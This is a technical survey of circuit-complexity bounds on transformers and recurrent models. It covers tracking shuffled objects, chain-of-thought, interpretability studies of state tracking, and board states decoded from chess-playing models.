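Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compute only functions in TC0. In their model, on an input of length *n*, the whole vector at a position has *c* log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*, so it can take at most *n*ᶜ values. A circuit can compute any function of the vector with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each possible value and one OR gate for each bit of the result. An attention score depends on two vectors, so its table has up to *n*²ᶜ rows, which is still polynomial. The only other operation is adding *n* numbers, for the softmax and the weighted sum of values, and threshold gates can do that in constant depth. If the addition takes *s* levels of gates, a transformer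 with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*, which doesn't depend on *n*.

The tables can be enormous. A model with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits at each position stores 65,536 bits per position. At an input length of 2,048, log₂ *n* is 11, so *c* is about 6,000 and a table has roughly *n*⁶⁰⁰⁰ rows. Doing the arithmetic number by number gives a far smaller circuit, but the bound is still asymptotic.

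More precise arithmetic doesn't help, because *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to numbers with polynomially many bits. TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide such numbers, multiply *n* of them together, and approximate the exponentials in the softmax with a truncated power series. Chiang's circuits are also uniform, meaning that one fast procedure describes the circuit for every input length.

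It follows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers solves the word problem of S5 at every length, even with a simple probe added, unless TC0 equals NC1. A report that the current order of five cups can be decoded from some layer after any number of moves would contradict the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but a report covering only lists of up to a hundred moves would not.

With constant precision, the bound can be proved without a conjecture. The final row shows whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and AC0 circuits cannot compute that. Real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers however long the input is, but for lists of 128 steps, logarithmic precision still seems the better idealisation. The stronger, constant-precision bound also rules out counting modulo two on long enough lists, yet He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers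 that added numbers modulo 60 correctly over 128 steps.

### Blank tokens and state-space models

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem places transformers inside TC0 but doesn't show that they can compute everything in it. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), researchers conjecture that ordinary transformers cannot.

Blank tokens after the input close this gap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that transformers with polynomially many blanks compute exactly TC0. They assumed average-hard attention, which splits its weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Their proof treats each TC0 problem as a question about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". For a question about *k* positions in an input of *n* tokens, the construction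 uses *n*ᵏ blanks, one for each way of choosing the positions. Three positions in an input of 100 tokens therefore take a million blanks. Each blank first evaluates the innermost part of the question for its own choice. Later layers add the phrases one by one, with each blank attending to the blanks that differ from it only in the position or positions the phrase is about. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, also obtained exactly TC0 for logarithmic precision, and exactly AC0 for constant precision.

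For padded transformers, the cup problem is therefore equivalent to the open question of whether TC0 equals NC1. If they are equal, some padded transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length. If they differ, no such transformer can, however much polynomial padding it has.

State-space models such as Mamba are also confined to TC0, even though they read the input in order and update a state at every token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed this in 2024, as Lee (2026) recalls in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. In Mamba, an update multiplies each entry of the state by a number and adds another number. A long run of such updates reduces to products and sums of ordinary numbers, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth. To follow the cups directly, the model would have to multiply its state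 by a full five-by-five matrix chosen by the current move. Multiplying a long list of such matrices is the word problem of S5 again. An ordinary recurrent network can apply such an update at every token, but it has to process the tokens one after another.

### Why four cups are easier than five

Barrington's translation fails for four cups because repeated commutators eventually do nothing. The commutators of the 24 shuffles of four cups, together with everything they combine into, make up a group of 12. Repeating this step with those 12 leaves 4, and repeating it again leaves only the shuffle that does nothing. Groups that shrink to that one shuffle are called solvable. With five cups, the first step reduces the 120 shuffles to the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps, a group called A5. The commutators of A5 give back all 60, so the group never shrinks further.

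A solvable group allows a constant-depth shortcut. With three cups, every shuffle is a rotation by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a swap of the first two cups. A rotation after an odd number of swaps counts backwards. So a network can track a list of shuffles of any length in two rounds of counting. It first counts the swaps before each shuffle, modulo two, and then adds up the rotations, modulo three, with a minus sign wherever the swap count is odd.

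Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, generalised this to all systems with a finite number of states, including those whose moves cannot be undone. They used a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any such system can be broken into simple components, each feeding into the next. If the system is solvable, every component is either a counter that wraps around or a memory cell that some inputs overwrite. One transformer layer can handle either kind. The total number of layers grows at most like *q*² log *q*, where *q* is the number of states, and does not depend on the length of the input. For a lift that cannot move past the top or bottom floor, they found that two layers are enough however many floors there are. For non-solvable systems, they proved that no constant number of layers is enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

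Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a wide range of these systems and found that ordinary training produces shortcuts. But the shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training.

### Doubling the reach with every layer

Even for five cups, the number of layers can be much smaller than the number of moves. At first, each position in the list holds only its own move. The first layer combines that move with the one from the position before. The second layer combines the resulting pair with the pair from two positions back, covering four moves. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 10 layers cover 1,024 moves and 20 cover about a million. Liu and colleagues proved that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for every finite-state system.

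Their construction needs different weights for each input length and leaves out residual connections. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both restrictions with a transformer that repeats one block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times. If the weights may differ between layers and lengths, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough. This guarantee is much weaker than the ideal doubling, because 10 layers cover only two moves and 1,024 moves take 45 layers. With 32 layers, the formula gives 64 moves, although the paper's introduction gives 107.

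Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how far trained models get. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of shuffles from A5, asking for the combined shuffle after every move. Training directly on long lists failed, so they started with lists of two moves and kept doubling the length. For each number of layers, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent. The results lay close to the line

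layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

with an *r*² of 0.93. So it took about five extra layers to double the length of the list.

Extra width helped much less. Across four widths from 128 to 1,024, the number of moves a six-layer model could track grew by only about seven each time the width doubled. By the fitted lines, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 tracks about 310 moves, and a six-layer model would need a width of around 2⁴⁹ to match it. That is an extreme extrapolation from four widths, but it agrees with the theory, in which a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 under any polynomial increase in width.

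He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2, 4 and 8 layers.

| Layers | Moves covered by combining pairs | Moves tracked by trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 (He and colleagues) |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 (He and colleagues) |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 (He and colleagues) |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 55 (line fitted by Merrill and Sabharwal) |
| 24 | 16.8 million | about 310 (line fitted by Merrill and Sabharwal) |

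The models with two and four layers tracked more moves than combining pairs allows, so a trained layer can evidently combine more than two moves at once. The deeper models tracked far fewer than combining pairs allows, so the figure of 1,024 moves for 10 layers is neither an upper limit nor a good forecast. The results also depend heavily on the training method, since the models with eight layers in one experiment tracked more moves than those with twelve in the other. The conjecture implies only that a constant number of layers isn't enough, not that the number has to grow as fast as the logarithm of the number of moves.

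### Written steps, and failures that the bound does not explain

When He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running result after every move, each step had its own forward pass, and the models solved every list of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing among the 60 shuffles in A5. The number of written steps also has to grow quickly enough with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens stays inside TC0, because there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length and a circuit can try them all in parallel.

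Current models can track long series of swaps when they write out the steps. Lee gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got all five documents right by reasoning alone. Sonnet wrote a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens, or about 28 per swap.

Without visible reasoning, language models fail on lists far too short for the bound to be the cause. In Lee's tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters combined two shuffles correctly in only 3 of 100 cases, a task that no theorem rules out. He and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3 per cent on lists of four or more moves from A5. The models did no better at adding numbers modulo 60, which TC0 circuits can do at any length.

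A failure on five cups is better evidence of the bound if the same network succeeds on a solvable group of the same size. He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, and their results partly meet this standard. At 128 moves and without written steps, the transformers were always right about sums modulo 60, which form a solvable group, and no better than guessing on A5. But they were right only a quarter of the time on another solvable group of 60 elements, even though a constant-depth solution is possible in theory. In this experiment, the models succeeded when the order of the moves made no difference, which is a stricter condition than solvability.

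### Random lists are as hard as any

The bound alone does not rule out that a network fails only on rare, contrived lists. Complexity theorists cannot rule this out for many problems, but they can for products in a group, using a random self-reduction that Miles credits to work by Kilian in 1988.

Take any list of shuffles *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, however contrived, and let *y* be the shuffle it amounts to. Draw *n* + 1 random shuffles *h*₀, …, *h*ₙ, and replace each move *g*ᵢ with

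*h*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹ *g*ᵢ *h*ᵢ

which means undoing *h*ᵢ₋₁, performing *g*ᵢ and then performing *h*ᵢ. Each random shuffle between two moves cancels, because the next move begins by undoing it. The new list therefore amounts to *h*₀⁻¹ *y* *h*ₙ. Given the answer to the new list, it takes only two more shuffles to recover *y*: put *h*₀ in front and undo *h*ₙ at the end. But the new list contains no trace of the old one. Since *h*ᵢ is equally likely to be any of the 120 shuffles, so is the *i*th new move, whatever *g*ᵢ and the earlier moves were.

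Now suppose that a transformer with a fixed number of layers is right on 99 per cent of random lists at every length. For any particular list, each disguised copy then gives the correct *y* with probability 0.99. A circuit can run 3*n* copies side by side and take the majority answer. The probability that at least half of the copies are wrong is at most

(2√(0.99 × 0.01))³ⁿ

which is less than 1/120ⁿ. Since there are only 120ⁿ lists of length *n*, at least one choice of the random shuffles gives the right majority for all of them. Those shuffles can be built into the circuit. Disguising the list, running the network and taking the vote each need only constant depth, so the result is a family of TC0 circuits that solves the word problem without error.

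If the conjecture holds even when the circuits for different list lengths may be unrelated, accuracy on random lists cannot stay at 99 per cent as the lists get longer. The same argument works for any fixed accuracy above one half.

For A5, He and colleagues prove that accuracy must fall to the level of guessing, assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture in which every circuit family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Their circuit compares how often each answer occurs with a stored profile of the network's errors. A majority vote would be unreliable, because a network that is only slightly better than guessing may give some wrong answer more often than the right one. The profile is the same for every original list, because the disguised lists are always uniformly random. Drawing *h*₀ at random also averages the profile over different numberings of the places. In A5, only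 the correct answer then makes the observed frequencies match the profile. This step fails in S5, because a network can count to work out whether the total shuffle is even or odd, then guess among the remaining 60. It is then right once in 60 times, twice as often as if it guessed among all 120.

These results apply to lists of shuffles drawn uniformly from the whole group. Lee's documents use only the ten possible swaps of two people, and disguising a list of swaps turns them into arbitrary shuffles. A network that handles random swaps well might do badly on the disguised lists, so the argument doesn't show that random swaps are hard on average. The worst-case bound still applies to lists of swaps, because any shuffle of five objects can be made with at most four swaps.

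### The standing of the conjecture

For logarithmic precision, all these impossibility results depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, which was still an assumption in Lee's paper of 18 November 2026. The proof that VP ≠ VNP, published the following week, doesn't show that they differ. The corresponding statement for ordinary circuits would be that certain counting problems have no polynomial-size circuits of depth (log *n*)². Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that the theorem doesn't imply this statement, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Even a proof of the statement would not separate TC0 from NC1, since it concerns much deeper circuits.

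The failure of the exponential-time hypothesis in October is a reason not to treat the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ as certain. If they turned out to be equal, the impossibility results for five cups would no longer hold, except at constant precision, but the measured limits of trained models would not change. Even then, the transformer that tracks five cups at every length might need too much padding to run in practice.

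Trained networks provide a little evidence about the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proposed in 2022 testing whether a problem lies outside TC0 by training a transformer on it. Perfect generalisation to harder instances would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. Experiments on A5 have not found such generalisation. But the transformers trained by He and colleagues also failed on a solvable group whose word problem is known to be in TC0, so failure on A5 is weak evidence about which circuits exist.

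## Tracking shuffled objects: what is found inside trained models

Trained transformers can follow shuffled cups through many more moves than they have layers. The constant-depth bound doesn't explain how, but the surrounding theory includes several constructions that a network might learn. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out what traces each construction would leave in the activations, then looked for them in trained models.

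### Four algorithms and their traces

In the sequential algorithm, each layer applies one more move. After one layer, the second position in the list holds the order of the cups after two moves. After two layers, the third position holds the order after three moves, and so on. In the parallel algorithm, a fixed number of layers finds the order after every move at once, however long the list. This is possible for three cups, where two rounds of counting are enough.

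The associative algorithm is the doubling method. After *l* layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ moves. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the whole list of moves takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which a few layers can do by counting. It then uses doubling to find the rest of the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas know of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, but it describes some of their trained networks well.

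To tell the algorithms apart, they used prefix patching, a kind of activation patching. They ran a network on a list of moves, changed the first move, and ran it again. During the second run, they replaced one layer's output vectors at the first few positions with those from the first run. If the original answer came back, the later layers were still getting the effect of the first move from those positions.

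Suppose a network uses the associative algorithm on eight moves. After one layer, the second position holds the combined effect of the first two moves, and later layers read it there, so restoring the first position alone no longer helps. After two layers, the researcher has to restore four positions, and after three layers, all eight. A probe for the current order gives a second sign of which algorithm the network uses, because each algorithm makes the order readable at different positions and layers.

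| Algorithm | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3, for eight moves | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | The order at one more position with each layer |
| Parallel | 1 at first, then all 8 once the answer is complete | The order at every position from one layer onwards |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | The order at twice as many positions with each layer |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 if the changed move has the same parity; otherwise all 8 as soon as the network has computed the parity | Parity at every position from an early layer; the full order as in the associative algorithm |

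### What the trained networks use

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million lists of 100 random shuffles, for both three and five objects. They trained networks on 90% of the lists to predict the objects' order after every shuffle. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers.

The networks consistently showed traces of either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different algorithms. In the parity-associative networks for three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right order a probability of one third, as expected from parity alone, which narrows the six possible orders to three.

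These networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles, which helps in counting them. The clearest such head did so at 90 per cent of list lengths for three objects and 84 per cent for five. In the associative networks, no head exceeded 6 per cent.

Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length of their training lists, and then accuracy fell steeply. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the parity-associative ones. In the parity-associative networks, the parity stayed correct on longer lists than the full order did. Earlier training also affected which algorithm a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict only parity later learned the parity-associative algorithm, even when they started from a pretrained Pythia model, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one.

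The sequential algorithm is impossible here because 12 layers cannot apply 100 moves one at a time. For five objects, the circuit bound doesn't rule out the parallel algorithm on lists of only 100 moves, so only the experiment could. For three objects, the theory permits the parallel algorithm at every length, but the networks still didn't use it. Some of them computed the parity in parallel but then combined blocks to find the rest, although counting would have been enough for that too. The theory supplied most of the candidate algorithms, but it could not predict which of the permitted ones the networks would learn.

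Li, Guo and Andreas point out that each algorithm must leave its traces, but finding them doesn't prove that the network runs that algorithm, so the real mechanism may be messier. If it is roughly associative, the vector at position 50 after three layers holds the combined effect of moves 43 to 50, not the order of the cups at any point in the shuffle. The correct order appears at each position in a later layer, but the network never computes one order from the previous one, just like the lift network that adds two bits.

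Larger language models seem to do something similar when they read ordinary sentences about changing situations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that they retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state step by step across tokens or layers.

### What writing adds

A network that writes down the order of the cups after every move needs only one update per forward pass. It has to find the last order it wrote and the next move, then look up the result in a table for 120 orders and 120 shuffles. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero. A result that took all the layers to compute returns as an input token, so the next pass can use all the layers again.

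A constant-precision transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. The position vectors encode the circuit, so the construction needs a different network for each input length.

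Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, writing one token per step. Their construction uses idealised attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. Such a transformer can therefore track any system with finitely many states, including five cups, by writing a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. They also prove that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes *n* tokens in time roughly proportional to *n*², so writing *n* tokens doesn't let the transformer solve problems that need much more time than that.

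Written steps could also help just by giving the network more correct answers to learn from. To check this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained some networks to output the running result at every position of the input, without feeding these outputs back in. With five objects, only the networks that could read their own steps did well. The others' accuracy was mostly around 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. These networks were shallow, whereas the 12-layer models of Li, Guo and Andreas learned from the same kind of labels without reading their own outputs, but only for lists of limited length.

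He and colleagues prove that a constant-depth computation cannot even imitate the written steps. If a network always tracks A5 correctly by writing, then on long enough lists the texts from any constant-depth imitator must differ from the network's own by a total variation distance of about 0.98, where 1 means the two never produce the same text. The proof rests on the same conjecture as their earlier result about guessing. The theorem applies even if people can't read the steps, so a network could carry the state in a code of its own.

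### An automaton in the last layers

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network computes each written step. The researchers trained networks similar to GPT-2 on three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60 (Z60), A5, and A4 × Z5, which combines the even shuffles of four cups with a counter modulo five. The networks learned all three when they wrote out their steps.

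The networks also scored perfectly on a test of whether they used their written steps. Each training list contained moves of only one kind, such as the 20 shuffles in A5 that cycle three cups. The test lists mixed the kinds, so a shortcut based on patterns in the training lists would probably have failed.

Activation patching showed that every step uses the same components. The first feed-forward network processes the current move, attention brings it to the position of the previous state, and the feed-forward networks in the last layers compute the next state. The last of these accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the score of the correct state.

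Zhang and colleagues then tried to assign each neuron to a state. There are 3,600 pairs of a state and a move, and each next state results from 60 of them. For each neuron, they picked the 60 pairs where it contributed most to the score of the correct next state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of those pairs led to that state. By this criterion, 90.0 per cent of the neurons in the last layer belonged to a state, and 15.5 per cent matched one perfectly.

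These figures are weaker evidence than they look. To calculate a neuron's contribution, the researchers multiplied its activation by how strongly it promotes the correct next state. A neuron that was equally active for all 3,600 pairs but promoted only one state would therefore get a perfect score.

A second measurement avoids this problem because it uses only which neurons are active. Two inputs activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they didn't. Some separation is expected from the network's accuracy alone, since it must distinguish the states somewhere before its output to name the next one correctly. The measurement also shows where this happens and that the separation is very clean.

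### Is a state on the page internal?

Once the network has written a state, finding it in the activations with a probe proves very little, because the state is now part of the input. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a world model is not "learned". Changing the written state is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that the network still predicted the next state almost perfectly when they put errors in older states, but accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent when they changed the latest one. A network that correctly applied the next move to the wrong state would also score about zero, because two different orders of the cups stay different after the same move.

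In this network, the written text holds the state and the weights hold the rule for updating it. Tracking the cups takes both, so the network by itself contains only the part of a world model that computes the next state from the current one. Whether the written state counts as "internal" depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. That choice affects the experiment, because a researcher who edits only activations may miss the variable that carries the state.

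Two variations show that the boundary can move. In one, Zhang and colleagues left out some intermediate states during training. Probes could then read the next three states from a single position, with later states appearing in deeper layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these states, the second disappeared too, so this network applied two or three moves in sequence within one forward pass.

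In the other variation, the researchers trained a network on texts in which the latest state was sometimes wrong, which raised its accuracy after such an error from 1.7 to 89.6 per cent. The network had learned to recover the true state from activations at the previous position, where it had computed that state before the wrong one appeared in the text. When they blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe on that layer could no longer find the correct next state.

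The method can fail on longer lists despite the theorem and the clean separation of states. After training on lists of up to 20 moves, the network got every state right in 99 per cent of lists at length 20, 87 per cent at 22, 24 per cent at 24 and none at 30. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths. The update is the same at every length, so the transformer may be failing to find the right move in the list. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a training format that attaches a marker to each swap and shuffles the swaps in the prompt, so the network must find the next swap by its marker instead of its position.

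### Easier and harder kinds of state

Many practical tasks don't involve swapping anything, so *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) divides state tracking into four tiers, based on the Krohn-Rhodes theorem. It compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a matrix at every token.

| Tier | Example of an update | Transformers trained on it | Gated DeltaNet trained on it |
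|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set *x* to 4 and never change it | Fail on much longer lists | Perfect up to 64,000 updates |
| Aperiodic | Set *x* to a new value | Fail on much longer lists | Perfect up to 64,000 updates |
| Soluble | Add 5 to *x*, modulo a fixed number | Fail on much longer lists | Perfect up to 64,000 updates |
| General | Swap *x* and *y* | Do not fully learn even the training lengths | Learns the training lengths, with limited success beyond them |

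The models in the table had 275 million parameters and trained on 8 to 256 updates. Their test problems came from StateBench and had 2 to 16 variables. Each problem has a matching version in all four tiers, so differences in length or number of variables can't explain the results. In theory, an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in the first three tiers at any length, but not every problem in the fourth if TC0 and NC1 differ. The trained transformers fell well short of this. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* found a similar contrast between transformers, which failed, and suitable recurrent networks, which succeeded, when it presented shuffles as program traces that sometimes print the current values.

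Gated DeltaNet also did better than one theorem would suggest. In a common version, its updates cannot reverse the sign of any part of the state, and earlier work had proved that such a network cannot tell whether it has seen an even or odd number of identical symbols. But that proof assumes exact arithmetic. Petty and colleagues give an example with numbers rounded to multiples of 1/25, in which the update multiplies the state by the matrix

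(1/25) × [16 12; 12 9]

With exact arithmetic, applying this update twice has the same effect as applying it once. If each multiplication is rounded, the update instead alternates between the states (9/25, 8/25) and (10/25, 7/25), so the network can track whether the number of updates is even or odd. A rounding rule can therefore make an impossibility theorem fail for a real network.

Petty and colleagues also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two tiers, but on the other two they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Constant depth can't fully explain these failures, because a single forward pass can in theory handle the soluble tier, and these models can also write out their reasoning.

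A limit on output length can produce the same pattern. Lee gave Opus 30 solvable problems of about 32,000 tokens and allowed at most 16,384 output tokens. Opus solved all 17 that it finished and hit the limit on the other 13. But the limit doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's results. It finished 28 problems and got one right. With four times the limit and a higher reasoning setting, it solved 4 of 30.

### Composing the moves outside the network

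Lee's exact-state layer uses a language model to read the shuffles and a separate program to combine them. Lee attaches a small trained classifier, the selector, to a language model whose weights stay fixed. After each event in the text, the selector reads the activations in a middle layer and identifies the shuffle. An ordinary program outside the model then combines the shuffles using a 120-by-120 table. If the selector's two best guesses are close, the program can mark the state as provisional or keep several possible states.

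With a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion parameters, the system read every event correctly in all 299 test documents. Each document had 43,687 events, for a total of about 13 million shuffles of five objects. When asked directly for the final order, the same language model was right in 296 of 299 cases after one event, but in only 2 of 299 after two events.

On a new machine, the system got 298 of 299 new documents right. In the other, it misread event 278, and the state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. A larger run got 472 of 473 right, just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system would get more than 99 per cent of such documents right.

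The selector and the table, counted together as a probe, would decode the order of five objects almost perfectly after more than 40,000 moves. But the language model only has to represent the individual moves, and the table does all the tracking. Requiring the probe to be simple rules out this case.

Larger models can identify the moves without a selector. Lee had seven models list the swaps in the room-swap documents, 50 lines at a time, and let the program combine them. All seven got every document right, including those with 1,000 swaps. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this reduced the median time per document from 136 to 10 seconds and the average cost from 33 to 15 cents. But the documents' format is so regular that a simple text-matching rule, used in place of the language model, solved all 15 in well under a millisecond each.

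Changes are harder to track in ordinary prose. Lee adapted a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to work out how a recorded field had changed from comments in software issue trackers. The model was right in 68.8 per cent of 500 cases, compared with 61.0 per cent for a rule based only on how often each value occurs. On questions about long conversations, adding the external program to GPT-6.1 Terra lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent.

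## Chess and Othello: board states decoded from game transcripts

A theorem and an experiment on transformers seem to contradict each other in chess. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking a chess board through any list of moves is NC1-complete, as is tracking five cups while they are shuffled, so the same bound applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers. Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on chess games in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* and read the board from their activations with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy.

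### Five cups on a chess board

Merrill and colleagues translate lists of cup shuffles into lists of chess moves. A black rook on a8 and four black queens on b8 to e8 stand in for the five cups. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves:

a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8

After each of Black's moves, White moves a piece from a1 to b1 or back. These twelve moves, six by each player, swap the two black pieces and leave everything else unchanged. Black moves only along rows and columns, as both rooks and queens can, so the same sequence works whichever of the five pieces stand on a8 and c8.

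Every other swap has a fixed list of the same kind, and any shuffle of five pieces takes at most four swaps. A list of *n* shuffles therefore becomes at most 48*n* chess moves, and translating it takes only one table lookup per shuffle. At the end, the rook stands on a8 exactly when the first cup is back in the first place. Deciding whether any given list returns the first cup to its place is NC1-hard, so tracking the whole board is too.

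The proof depends on the notation, which gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it enters. To find out what stands on c8, a reader has to find the last move that ended there, then work out what stood on that move's starting square just before it, and so on back to a piece that had not yet moved. This takes one step for each move the piece has made.

Standard chess notation names the piece instead. If the rook starts on a8, Black's first two moves become "Ra7" and "Qc6", and Black's most recent "R" move gives the rook's current square. A single layer of attention can find that move, so the translated puzzle is no longer hard. Merrill and colleagues suggest only that standard notation may make tracking easier in general. It also adds a difficulty, because "Nf3" gives the square a knight moved to but not the one it came from.

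The wording of ordinary text can likewise affect how hard it is to track state. Merrill and colleagues note that tracking objects in stories is NC1-complete in a version where five people trade coins, but not in one published format.

### A board inside a chess model

Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million human games written in standard notation. The networks were given no boards or rules, but more than 99 per cent of their moves were legal. Memory of the training games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games against a chess program, every game differed from all the training games by the twentieth move.

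For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose among 13 possible contents: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. The best probes were right on 99.1 per cent of squares for the smaller network and 99.6 per cent for the larger one. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75 per cent.

Karvonen then tested whether the networks use this board by removing pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen took a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted its probe direction from the residual stream, leaving the game text unchanged. After this edit, 92.0 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5 per cent before.

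Most of that improvement could come from an edit that just stops the network from moving the piece. But only 85.4 per cent of the new moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. These moves are better evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. The edits also had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct.

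### Why the theorem and the probe are compatible

The theorem is about exact tracking, whereas an accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square leaves about one wrong square for every four boards. Game length matters more. Karvonen's networks take at most 1,023 characters of input, or roughly 184 moves, which is enough for 15 of the swaps in the proof, or as few as three arbitrary shuffles. Eight-layer transformers have learned to track more than a hundred shuffles, so the bound is no reason to expect failure here.

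Real games also leave little room for such swaps. The swaps contain no captures or pawn moves, so either player could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule during the ninth swap, but the theorem does not account for draws.

Karvonen's experiment doesn't show how transformers handle the harder notation. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games written as source and target squares. The networks had to output the complete state after every move. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right contents for all 64 squares, the side to move, the special moves still available, and two move counters. The transformers with more layers were also wider, so the results don't isolate the effect of depth.

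| Layers | Human games | Random legal games cut to the same lengths | Random legal games played to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| 2 | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| 4 | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |

Six layers are almost always enough for human games, even in the notation for which the theorem holds, because the chains of moves are short. The test games average 69 moves and start with 32 pieces, so a typical piece moves about twice. The network is not just recalling positions, since accuracy was still 99.95 per cent when Walker and Lyons left out all positions that also occur in the training games.

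The share of wrong states rises from 0.04 to 2.62 per cent in random games of the same length. Every individual move in these games also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens aren't the cause. The network apparently relies partly on patterns in human play, some of which don't hold when the moves are random.

Random games played to the end last 328 moves on average, and the six-layer transformer breaks down on the later moves. It gets 80 per cent of states right around move 170, 38 per cent around move 330, and almost none after move 400. Over all positions in these games, it gets the 64 squares right in 81 per cent of cases and the complete state in 73 per cent. The collapse looks like the failure that the theorem predicts, but something other than the circuit bound must cause at least part of it, because the recurrent networks in the same study also get no states right by move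 500. One of those networks can multiply blocks of its state by eight-by-eight matrices chosen by the current move, which in theory is enough to track five cups for ever. The move counters may be one cause, since long games push them to values that are rare in human play.

Around move 510, no complete state was right, but 93 per cent of the individual entries were still correct. A per-square probe score can therefore be high even when the network no longer tracks the exact position.

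### Following a game and winning it

Playing chess well is much harder than following a game. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981, as *Regular Boardgames* (2017) recounts, that deciding whether the first player can force a win on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete. Such problems provably take more than polynomial time, so no single transformer with a fixed number of layers can play perfectly at every board size. This conclusion doesn't depend on any conjecture about TC0 and NC1. It has no bearing on whether a network represents the board, because updating a position after a given move doesn't require finding a good move.

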